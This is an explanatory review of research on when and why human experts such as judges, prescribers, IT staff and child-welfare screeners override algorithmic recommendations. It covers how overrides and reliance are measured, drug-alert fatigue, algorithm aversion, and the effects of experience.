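# When and why human experts override algorithmic recommendations

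## What counts as an override, and how is it measured?

Many institutions now show their experts a computer's prediction or proposal and leave the decision to the expert. A judge sees a risk score before setting bail, a radiologist sees a scan on which software has marked a shadow, and a caseworker sees a number next to a report of child neglect. A *recommendation* is any such output, whether a score, a ranking, an alert or a proposed decision. An expert *overrides* a recommendation when their final decision differs from it. Psychologists, economists, doctors, criminologists and operations researchers have studied when experts override recommendations, what reasons they give, and whether the decisions get better or worse as a result.

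Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, use "algorithm" for any tool that systematically processes information and produces an assessment or a recommended decision. This covers both a parole checklist from the 1920s and the large language models behind today's chatbots, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

### An application and a number

An admissions officer at a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 season reads an applicant's school grades, essays, activities and letters of recommendation, and also sees a score from 1 to 10. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built the models behind the score from the university's own past decisions, using a standard machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees. A 10 means that the applicant is in the top tenth by predicted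 chance of admission. No score admits or eliminates anyone automatically, and the officer makes the decision after seeing it.

The models' inputs did not include the letters of recommendation or the school counsellors' reports. The officer therefore had some *private information*, meaning facts relevant to the outcome that are available to the expert but not to the algorithm.

It is hard to say whether the officer overrides the score by turning down an applicant with a 10. The university admitted 5.44 per cent of 19,545 applicants, but roughly a tenth of all applicants had a 10, so even an officer who strictly followed the ranking would have refused nearly half of the 10s. A score is an assessment, not a recommended decision. To count overrides, a researcher therefore has to pick a cut-off above which the score amounts to "admit", and the count depends on that cut-off.

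This problem doesn't arise when the algorithm proposes a decision. If the screen shows "reject" and the officer admits the applicant, the override is easy to count. A proposed decision also makes clear whether the recommendation was a *favourable verdict*, meaning good for the person or project being assessed ("admit", "low risk"), or an *unfavourable* one ("reject", "high risk").

A default goes further, because it takes effect unless someone acts. Lee and colleagues cite a bail reform in Kentucky that set a recommended default from defendants' risk scores. A judge who leaves a default alone may have agreed with it or may not have given it much thought, and the court record looks the same either way. Institutions can also make it harder to override the algorithm. Lee and colleagues also mention a child-welfare hotline where workers needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

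Alerts are different because they appear only in some cases. Prescribing software may warn a doctor that two drugs interact, and a doctor who dismisses the warning and prescribes both has overridden it. But the doctor may also take the absence of a warning to mean that a prescription is safe. A hospital that logs only dismissed alerts will miss the cases in which an alert should have appeared but didn't.

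### When overriding pays

The simplest case is a yes-or-no decision in which one answer later proves right. The recommendation is either right or wrong, and the expert either follows or overrides it.

| | Expert follows | Expert overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | Correct decision | Error: *under-reliance* |
| Recommendation wrong | Error: *over-reliance* | Correct decision: *corrective override* |

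An expert who overrides a correct recommendation can do harm by accepting a case that should have been refused (a *wrongful approval*) or refusing one that should have been accepted (a *wrongful rejection*).

The table records outcomes but not their causes, for which researchers often use two terms. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without using available evidence that contradicts it. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. An expert who follows a wrong recommendation has over-relied on it, but this is not automation bias if the file contained no evidence against the recommendation.

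For example, an algorithm gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. Expert A overrides 20 of its recommendations, 8 of which were wrong. A corrects 8 errors but changes 12 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 80 + 8 − 12 = 76 correct. Expert B also overrides 20 recommendations, but 12 of them were wrong, so B ends with 80 + 12 − 8 = 84 correct.

In general, if an expert makes *k* overrides and *c* of them are corrective, the number of correct decisions changes by *c* − (*k* − *c*), or 2*c* − *k*. Overriding therefore increases the number of correct decisions only if *c* is greater than *k*/2, meaning that more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

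This standard is hard to meet. Because a fifth of the recommendations are wrong, someone who overrode 20 cases at random would catch about 4 errors and end with about 68 correct cases. Expert A caught 8, twice as many as chance would predict, and still made the results worse. A better algorithm makes the standard even harder to meet. If it were right in 95 cases, an expert who overrode 20 and caught all 5 errors would still lower the number of correct cases to 85 (95 + 5 − 15). The override rate alone doesn't show whether overriding helps, since A and B have the same rate.

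The rule of one half assumes that all errors do equal harm, but they often don't. If accepting a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as overriding a right one, each corrective override offsets three mistaken ones, and the expert's overrides reduce total harm if more than a quarter of them are corrective. Having three or more options complicates the rule further, because an expert can replace one wrong answer with another.

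These calculations also require knowing which recommendations were wrong, which is often impossible. A court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have come back for trial, a problem known as *selective labels*. In admissions there may be no correct answer, since the university is putting together a class with several competing aims. Lee and colleagues therefore test only whether a different score leads to a different decision. Advice from language models often can't be checked for correctness either. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose checking whether the model still gives the same advice when the question is repeated, reworded, or asked about a slightly different situation. That is a sensible fallback, although a model can give consistent advice that is wrong.

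### Advice that comes as a number

When both the advice and the decision are quantities, such as a price, a sentence length or a probability, "follow or override" is too coarse. People move part of the way. The standard measure of how far they move is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it entirely. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 laypeople to guess how heavy a man was from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them guess again. All participants saw the same estimate, the average of 415 earlier guesses, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The first group gave it an average weight of 0.45 and the second 0.30. For someone whose first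 guess was 143 pounds, 20 below the estimate, a weight of 0.45 means moving up 9 pounds to 152, and a weight of 0.30 means moving up 6 pounds to 149.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, take a weight of 0.5 as the rational benchmark, since the average of two independent and well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than either one. They pooled 129 datasets, most of them on human advice, and found that people moved 32 per cent of the way towards advisors whose description suggested poor advice, 37 per cent towards neutral ones and 48 per cent towards good ones. People underweight advice in general, so a low weight on an algorithm's advice is not by itself a sign of hostility to algorithms. The 0.5 benchmark also assumes that the advisor is about as accurate as the person being advised. The average of 415 guesses is much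 more accurate than one person's guess (the man weighed 164 pounds), so Logg's participants relied too little on the "algorithm" even though they preferred it.

The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, small changes in the final estimate can produce extreme values. For example, a person who starts at 162, sees 163 and settles on 165 gets a weight of 3. To limit such values, Logg and colleagues set those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. In one of its analyses, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does the same and also drops rounds in which the advice was fewer than five units from the first estimate.

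Averages can also hide how individuals respond to advice. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or from one in which half the people adopt it and half ignore it. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 conference paper by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, reanalysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies, separating people who declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised, and full adoption was fairly rare.

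### Agreement is not reliance

*Reliance* is the degree to which seeing the recommendation changes the person's decision. Organisations rarely measure it. They have records of what the software recommended and what the expert decided, so they compute how often the two match.

The match rate can greatly overstate how often a recommendation changes an expert's decision. In the earlier example of 100 cases, experts A and B each ended up agreeing with the algorithm 80 times. Suppose each expert had written down a decision before seeing the recommendation, that this decision matched the recommendation in 60 cases, and that neither expert later abandoned a matching answer. The recommendation could then have changed only the other 40 decisions. The expert switched to the algorithm's answer in 20 of those cases and overrode it in the other 20, so only 20 of each expert's 80 agreements came from a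 changed decision.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that the final decision matches the recommendation, given that the recommendation differs from the person's own judgment. For A and B, that is 20 out of 40, or 0.5. Reliance is undefined when the person's judgment and the recommendation are the same.

For a fuller comparison, we also assume that the algorithm is wrong in 15 of the 40 disagreements and right in the other 25. The measures below are the usual ones, with formulas from *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

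| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction: final decisions that match the recommendation | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Switch fraction: first disagreed, then gave way | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Relative AI reliance: gave way when the recommendation was right | 13 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Relative self-reliance: held firm when it was wrong | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Correct final decisions | 76 | 84 |

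Both experts would have scored 70 alone. A scores 76 with the algorithm's help but would have scored 80 by accepting every recommendation. B scores higher than both the algorithm and B's own unaided judgment. Guo and colleagues separate the losses that come from relying on an algorithm too much or too little overall from those that come from failing to tell which cases call for relying on it. A and B rely on the algorithm to the same degree, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from how well they pick those cases. Telling A to trust the algorithm more would help a little, but A would gain more from learning to pick cases as B does.

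The conventional count of over-reliance has the same defect as the agreement rate, because it includes cases where the person's first answer already matched the recommendation. A follows 12 wrong recommendations, but in 5 of those cases A's first answer was the same wrong answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes this overlap as the main objection to the older measures. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) accordingly excludes such cases when it scores reliance.

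In that review, 20 of the 22 experiments recorded a first decision before showing the advice, and 20 used laypeople or crowd workers. The most exact measurements in this field therefore come largely from people who do not do the job being studied. Working experts seldom record a first decision, and requiring them to do so might change their behaviour, because people who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it.

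The alternative is to use a comparison group of similar cases decided without the recommendation. Allen and Choudhury did something like this with corporate IT support staff, who resolved some problem reports by hand and others with a machine-learning tool that listed likely solutions. The cases resolved by hand show what the workers would have done without the tool.

The admissions study shows how much agreement can differ from reliance. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but this doesn't establish that officers were following it. The models had learned from the same university's earlier decisions, so they would have predicted the officers' choices fairly well even if no officer had looked at the screen.

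To separate the two explanations, Lee and colleagues trained two models of similar accuracy on slightly different years of data. The models gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants, and officers were shown one of the two scores at random. (Deliberately showing a worse score than an applicant deserved would have been unethical.) Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

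The margin of error in that result leaves room for an effect of about one percentage point, which would be a quarter of these applicants' admission rate of about 4 per cent. The two scores also typically differed by only a step or two. Every officer saw some score, so the experiment cannot show how seeing a score at all affects officers, for instance in the order in which they read the files. It does show that the slope of the graph did not measure reliance.

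The gap can be smaller for numerical advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, investors received one of two recommendations from an AI system. Their average weight on advice was 0.41, with the 77 who changed nothing counted as zero. Comparing the two groups gave 0.368, meaning that the recommendations moved the groups' portfolios apart by 36.8% of the distance between the two recommendations. There was no reason to expect the two figures to match, because the weight on advice divides each investor's move by that investor's own distance from the advice, while the group comparison divides by the distance between the recommendations.

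### Where the question came from

Psychologists first asked whether experts could beat a formula, and only much later what experts do when they are shown one. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Burgess, who counted how many of 21 favourable or unfavourable facts applied to each man. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's method at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and that they left a sizable share of cases undecided. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used two variables, a test score and a school record. The counsellors had the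 same information, along with questionnaires, further tests and an interview. Their predictions were as accurate as the equation's for women but less accurate for men.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book, which also gave the debate the terms *clinical* prediction, where a person combines the facts mentally, and *statistical* prediction, where a formula combines them. Grove and Meehl later reported that the formula did at least as well as the person in every study. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with making the question central to applied psychology.

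Grove and Meehl's meta-analysis covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted a win only when the margin was clear, such as 60 per cent correct against 50. The formula won in 64 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and the two were about even in the other 64. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never had less. With so many ties, the popular summary that formulas beat experts is a bit too strong, but a tie is a weak result for experts when they had more information than the formula. The 8 studies that the clinicians won had nothing obvious in common.

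These studies compared the expert alone with the formula alone, so they do not settle whether an expert who has seen the formula's output should ever depart from it. Expert B would score below the algorithm in Meehl's comparison, 70 to 80, yet still improves on it by overriding it. Meehl himself allowed for rare, decisive facts outside the formula, such as a broken leg. But Grove and Meehl were dismissive of colleagues who said they used both methods, because someone still has to combine the facts about a patient in one way or the other.

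Meehl also reported that clinicians disbelieved his findings. As Logg and colleagues point out, that was an anecdote about how experts received his research, and decades passed before anyone tested whether people distrust algorithms.

Research on automation in aviation developed separately. The engineering psychologists who studied cockpits had almost the opposite worry, that crews stopped checking their instruments because the automatic system usually worked. The terms "complacency" and "automation bias" come from that research. The difference between a pilot's position and the admissions officer's also matters for counting overrides. An autopilot is already flying the aircraft, and the pilot overrides it by taking back control, often within seconds, whereas the admissions officer's number has no effect until the officer decides.

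## How often do experts override, and what makes it more likely?

Override rates run from under a fifth of cases to nearly all of them. Drug-allergy alerts are at the top. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 of them at an Alabama hospital in 2023, and prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent. For warnings that two drugs interact, the rate was 92 per cent at the Saudi hospital in Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari's *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), and 60 per cent in the American primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*

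In the first randomised field trial of a risk score, judges followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, according to the review *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). The score, the Public Safety Assessment, combines nine facts about a defendant. In Allen and Choudhury's experiment, IT support staff rejected a tool's top suggestion on 18 per cent of tickets.

| Who decided | Algorithm | Year | Override rate | Approval needed? |
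|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital prescribers, Alabama (Masud and colleagues) | Rule-based allergy alerts | 2023 | 98.9% of alerts | No, but they had to pick a reason |
| Hospital doctors, Saudi Arabia (Alanazi and colleagues) | Drug-interaction alerts | 2020 | 92% of alerts | No, reason recorded |
| Primary care prescribers, US (*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*) | Drug-interaction alerts, screened for importance | 2009–2011 | 60% of alerts | No, reason recorded |
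| Judges before trial, US (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi) | Nine-factor risk score | Published 2023–2025 | 30% of cases | No |
| IT support staff, India (Allen and Choudhury) | Machine-learning tool that matches tickets to fixes | Published 2022 | 18% of tickets | No |

These figures are hard to compare directly. A drug alert appears only after a doctor has chosen a drug that the software flags, so every alert marks a disagreement. A judge sees a risk score in every case, including those where the judge would have made the same decision without it. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders at a Seoul emergency department in 2019–20. Even if the doctors had overridden every alert, they would have departed from the software on only 10.5 per cent of orders,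 about a third of the judges' rate.

The judges' 70 per cent also measures how often they matched the algorithm, not how much they relied on it. The trial found no significant difference in wrong predictions of reoffending between judges who saw the score and judges who didn't. In a 2019 laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, participants changed their own prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's.

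The measured override rate also depends on what counts as an override. An earlier study of the Seoul hospital's alerts used computer logs alone and put the rate at 61.9 per cent. Park and colleagues then read patients' records for 382 alerts, and also counted an override when a doctor dropped an order after the alert but entered it again within 48 hours. Of the 182 alerts listed as heeded in the logs, at least 155 were overrides by this measure. That brought the override rate in the sample to 92.9 per cent, which suggests that studies based on logs can miss many overrides. The department's overall rate would be different, because the sample came from 20 different alerts that doctors often dismissed.

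Other counts err in the opposite direction. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reason for overriding was "will monitor as recommended" (33 per cent), followed by "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27 per cent). These doctors kept the drug but said they would take the recommended precaution. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined blood-pressure alerts for patients with kidney disease. Users overrode 59.6 per cent of 1,243 alerts, most often because they wanted to repeat the measurement, and postponed another 14.6 per cent until the next visit. If postponing counts as overriding, the rate is 74 per cent.

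Differences in the quality of the advice probably explain some of the remaining gap. The IT tool's top suggestion was right about 90 per cent of the time, whereas reviewers in Seoul judged only 7.3 per cent of the sampled alerts relevant to the patient.

### Drug-safety alerts

The alerts in Alabama and Seoul come from rules in a commercial drug database, not from machine learning. In Alabama, the software compares each new order with the patient's recorded allergies. A match is definite if the patient is allergic to the ordered drug, probable if the allergy is to another drug of the same class, such as morphine when the doctor has ordered codeine, and possible if the drugs belong to different classes but might still provoke the same reaction. The software then halts the order and shows an alert, and the prescriber either accepts it or overrides it and picks a reason from a menu.

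Interaction alerts check a new drug against the others the patient takes. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, these alerts often recommend monitoring, changing a dose or stopping one of the drugs. Seoul's alerts are passive, meaning text appears beside the order and the doctor can continue without responding.

Only 9.7 per cent of the Alabama alerts were definite matches. In 70 per cent of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52 per cent of all cases the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues take this as a sign that the patient tolerates the drug, and estimate that the hospital could switch off between 52 and 70 per cent of its allergy alerts. They may well be right, but they infer tolerance from the earlier doses rather than from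 records of how patients responded. Prescribers at the hospital override nearly all alerts, so many of those doses presumably followed earlier overrides.

The reasons that prescribers entered are little help in explaining why they overrode alerts. "Interaction noted, will take precautions" accounted for 42.8 per cent, "Chart Review: No action" for 29.1 per cent, "Essential therapy, will take precautions" for 14.8 per cent and "Allergy information not correct" for only 0.4 per cent. None of the nine most frequent reasons was that the patient had taken the drug before. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect the alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. In another Saudi study, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, prescribers overrode 95 per cent of 4.4 million alerts and gave no reason for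 37.7 per cent.

Reviewers have checked patients' charts to judge whether overrides were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, with override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. Reviewers judged 63.4 to 100 per cent of allergy alert overrides appropriate, but 0 to 95 per cent of drug interaction alert overrides. The second range is so wide that it must partly reflect differences in how reviewers judged the overrides, since each study wrote its own criteria and some accepted a stated intention to monitor the patient as sufficient justification.

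*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* is useful because it studied practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Reviewers still approved of 68.2 per cent of the 496 overrides they examined. The rest exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to certain drug combinations. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so the results may make other prescribers look worse than they are.

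In the Seoul data, doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts and followed 13. They overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts and wrongly followed 8, and the reviewers could not classify the remaining 6. So 340 of 355 overrides, or 96 per cent, were corrective, far more than the half needed for overriding to help on balance when all errors do equal harm. But the doctors also overrode more than half of the relevant alerts. Their overrides did more good than harm unless missing a relevant alert is at least 23 times as harmful as following an irrelevant one (340 divided by 15), which it could be for a severe drug reaction. These numbers are rough because the reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, and less about which responses were appropriate.

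### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for such high rates is *alert fatigue*, in which people who see mostly irrelevant alerts get into the habit of dismissing all of them. The Alabama data fit this explanation, because the severity of the recorded reaction made almost no difference. Prescribers overrode 98.5 per cent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9 per cent of the rest.

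But a high override rate can also mean that doctors know something about the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of the alerts it examined were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the particular patient. The fatigue explanation also fits badly for alerts about patients with a genetic variant that slows the breakdown of anti-inflammatory painkillers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed 2,361 of these alerts from 2020 to 2024. Doctors overrode 60 per cent when the patient had taken such a drug before, and only 4 per cent (37 of 949) when the patient hadn't. The overall override rate was 40 per cent in both 2020 and 2024, and slightly lower in between.

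Those doctors were clearly not dismissing every alert by reflex, so the habit is not inevitable. They also saw far fewer of these alerts in five years than the Alabama prescribers saw allergy alerts in one, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove that alert volume causes fatigue.

### Aversion and appreciation

Most drug alerts are poor advice for the patient at hand, so doctors unsurprisingly reject them. But people also reject advice that is better than their own judgment, which is harder to explain. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, participants forecast outcomes such as how well MBA students would do, and chose whether to be paid based on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had watched the model perform, and so had seen its mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it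 beat the human forecaster.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) cites studies with similar findings. In these studies, people expected near-perfect performance from algorithms and quickly lost trust in them after an error, whether or not it was serious. They excused the same mistake more readily in a person.

In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported an apparently opposite result, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave the same estimate more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. But they had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and they were comparing it with strangers. Even those who were told the estimate came from an algorithm relied slightly more on their own first guess. A person can prefer algorithms to strangers and still prefer their own judgment to both. Dietvorst's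 participants had to choose one forecaster outright, so they could not express a partial preference.

The kind of task matters too. According to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that aversion to algorithms was stronger for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also lists ethical concerns about high-risk decisions as a cause. Neither factor applies to guessing a man's weight from a photograph.

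The two findings mostly don't conflict, because they come from different situations. Neither experiment used people doing their own jobs, but Logg and colleagues also tested professionals who worked on national security for the US government. According to Allen and Choudhury, these experts heavily discounted advice from both algorithms and people, which made their forecasts less accurate. Experts who seem averse to algorithms may often just be reluctant to take advice from anyone.

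Dietvorst's result suggests that working experts should override an algorithm more often over time, since they have years to see it fail. The field evidence is mixed. Stevenson and Doleac, as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that a sentencing risk score in Virginia influenced judges less over time. The judges may have been disappointed by its errors, or the novelty may have worn off. The painkiller alerts showed no such trend over five years.

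### Experience

Allen and Choudhury's study is the most informative on experience because it compares the same people with and without the algorithm. A large Indian technology company gave 153 volunteers from its IT staff eight support tickets each, four to resolve by hand and four with an algorithmic tool that carried out whichever of its suggested fixes they chose. For most staff, the two sets contained the same problems with small changes in the details. Overall, staff resolved 70 per cent of tickets with the tool and 68 per cent by hand, which was not a significant difference.

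That average conceals large differences between groups:

| Experience in IT | Change in share of tickets resolved with the tool |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | −21 percentage points |
| Over 3 and up to 6 years | +16 |
| Over 6 and up to 9 years | +20 |
| More than 9 years | −5 (not statistically significant) |

When the analysis includes only each ticket's first appearance, the gain for staff with three to six years' experience disappears, while the gain for those with six to nine years stays at 21 points. The loss among the least experienced grows.

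Across all groups, staff rejected a correct top suggestion on 14.2 per cent of tickets and corrected a wrong one on 3.6 per cent, so only a fifth of these overrides were corrective. The tool's top suggestion was right on 90.2 per cent of tickets, while staff chose the right fix on 79.6 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases where staff rejected a correct suggestion, they chose no fix and left the ticket for someone to resolve by hand later, so the usual result was a delay rather than a wrong fix.

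Newer and older staff seem to have rejected good advice for different reasons. Newer staff skipped harder tickets, which took their peers about nine minutes longer to resolve than the tickets the newer staff attempted. In interviews, they said they couldn't tell whether the suggestion was right. The most experienced staff skipped easy and hard tickets alike. They said they understood the connected systems better than the tool did and would be held responsible for any damage (a later section covers blame). Among the tickets that staff did attempt, more experienced staff succeeded more often, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance in the strictest version of the analysis.

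The least and most experienced staff rejected correct advice at similar rates, which complicates the common claim that experts are the most averse to algorithms. But the experiment lasted only four hours per person, and no participant was older than 35, so it can't show how a surgeon or judge with 30 years' experience would behave.

### Confidence, disagreement and time pressure

Confidence is a plausible cause of overriding, but researchers have mostly inferred its role. Allen and Choudhury cite a long-standing explanation that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. An expert has more reasons than a novice, and may also be too sure of them. One IT worker with 13 years' experience objected to running a fix "blindly" when the tool gave only a short label for it. The worker may have been overconfident, or may have been responding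 sensibly to a tool that didn't show how it worked.

The effect of disagreement on overrides is also hard to measure, because working experts seldom record their own judgement before seeing the algorithm's recommendation. In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues cite research in which physicians were especially sceptical of algorithms that contradicted their intuition.

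Their results suggest that this scepticism makes predictions less accurate. They used records of 1,537 organ transplants to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days, and built a "centaur" model that takes the human expert's prediction as one of its inputs. The algorithm alone was more accurate than the experts, and the centaur was more accurate than either. The centaur's accuracy improved as the human and algorithmic predictions diverged, because each then contained information the other lacked. If that applies more widely, experts tend to dismiss the algorithm in the cases where combining the two would help most. But a doctor who sees a surprising score has to guess how much weight the human view deserves, which the centaur computes.

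Time pressure could make overrides more or less likely, depending on which response is quicker. A hurried doctor can dismiss a pop-up with a click, whereas a hurried caseworker may find it easier to accept a proposed decision than to write a different one. In one study, emergency doctors overrode only 3 of 75 painkiller alerts, the lowest rate of any specialty, while rheumatologists overrode 57 per cent. But the Seoul doctors, who also worked in emergency medicine, dismissed nearly all of the alerts in their sample. The alerts' relevance and the patient's history probably matter more here than haste, though neither study measured how rushed the doctors were.

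### Adjusting the output, and obstacles to overriding

In a follow-up to their 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output, even slightly. Dean and colleagues also cite a study by Kawaguchi (2021) in which people followed recommendations more often when the algorithm had taken their forecasts into account. But the most experienced staff turned down good suggestions from the IT tool even though they could correct details such as a server address before running a fix. They couldn't inspect the steps the fix would take.

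Requiring people to give a reason seems to do little by itself to reduce overrides, as the Alabama rate shows, but stronger obstacles do reduce them. The hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2 per cent and reminders stopped 1 per cent. Some of the difference arises because the hospital assigned different kinds of problem to different levels.

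Obstacles to overriding block good overrides as well as bad ones. If the Seoul hospital had made its sampled alerts impossible to dismiss, it would have prevented 15 harmful overrides and 340 justified ones. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System* therefore recommends mandatory alerts for drugs that a patient must not take, and reminders for low-risk problems.

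## What reasons do experts give, and what do their decisions show?

The reasons recorded in drug-alert logs explain little about why doctors override the alerts. Better evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where researchers sat beside child-welfare workers and asked them to think aloud. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener gathers the facts and recommends whether to investigate the family ("screen in") or not ("screen out"), and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, both have also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a machine-learning model that uses county records such as earlier reports, criminal history and public mental-health treatment.

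The score runs from 1 to 20. The version in use until November 2018 made two predictions: whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. The screen showed the higher of the two. Workers treated 15 or more as advice to investigate and 9 or less as advice not to. A foster-care score of 18 or more made an investigation mandatory unless a supervisor documented a reason for overriding it, and supervisors overrode the requirement for 21 per cent of these children. The later version predicts only foster care.

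*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) and *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) both draw on visits in July 2021 to the same nine call screeners and four supervisors, so their agreement about workers' reasons is not independent confirmation. Those reasons fall into five kinds: a fact missing from the data, a belief that the score is miscalculated or based on bad records, a goal the algorithm does not optimize for, doubt about the tool itself, and fear of a serious mistake.

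### Facts missing from the data

One family's score was high mainly because the father's records counted towards it. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and since nothing else suggested immediate danger, workers overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and workers decided to investigate. A third family scored 20, the maximum, but the caseworker wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing.

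Screeners get much of this private information from phone calls. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. A screener who has spoken to both parents may conclude that the reports come from a feud and that the child is safe. Since 2018 the model has included the type of allegation, but only in broad categories such as "neglect" or "caregiver substance abuse", which are too coarse to identify a feud.

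Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish relevant facts that a judge can see and an algorithm can't, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. The distinction is sound, but a judge may struggle to apply it, because remorse and demeanour can look much the same in a courtroom. We can't conclude that an extra fact predicts anything just because an expert cites it (a later section covers tests of this).

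### Bad records and misjudged weights

An expert can have the same facts as the algorithm and still think it weighs them wrongly. Six caseworkers and three supervisors said the tool scored families too high if they had a long history of using public services and too low if they had little. The county's databases record treatment at public clinics but not visits to a private therapist. One caseworker reviewed a report about a fifteen-year-old who had not seen a dentist in five years and needed nine root canals. His dentist had known and had not reported it, and the caseworker thought this was because the boy was white.

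In another example from the study by Cheng and colleagues, a worker dismissed a prison record from ten years earlier as having "nothing to do with what's going on today", according to a summary by GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota.

Some of the workers' beliefs about the model were wrong. Several thought that being on welfare raised a family's score, but the tool had stopped using welfare records in November 2018. According to the county, receiving benefits had been associated with a lower score for 45 per cent of families. Workers also believed that larger families scored higher. Additional parents and alleged perpetrators do raise the score, but additional children lower it. One screener told the researchers that the allegation made no difference to the score, then saw a score rise after adding new allegations to an old case.

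The county was partly responsible for these mistakes. It had told workers little about the model for fear that they would manipulate the inputs, so they learned by guessing scores in advance and running slightly different versions of the same case. Their complaint about records may still be broadly right. As one supervisor pointed out, poor families also tend to have other public records, and some of those raise the score.

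### A different goal

Many workers also thought the tool predicted the wrong thing. They looked for immediate danger, such as an empty fridge, a child often left alone or a caregiver on drugs, while the tool predicts events over two years. They considered foster care a poor proxy for abuse because children also enter it for other reasons, such as conflict with their parents. One screener added that investigating a family itself makes foster care more likely, since only the agency can remove a child.

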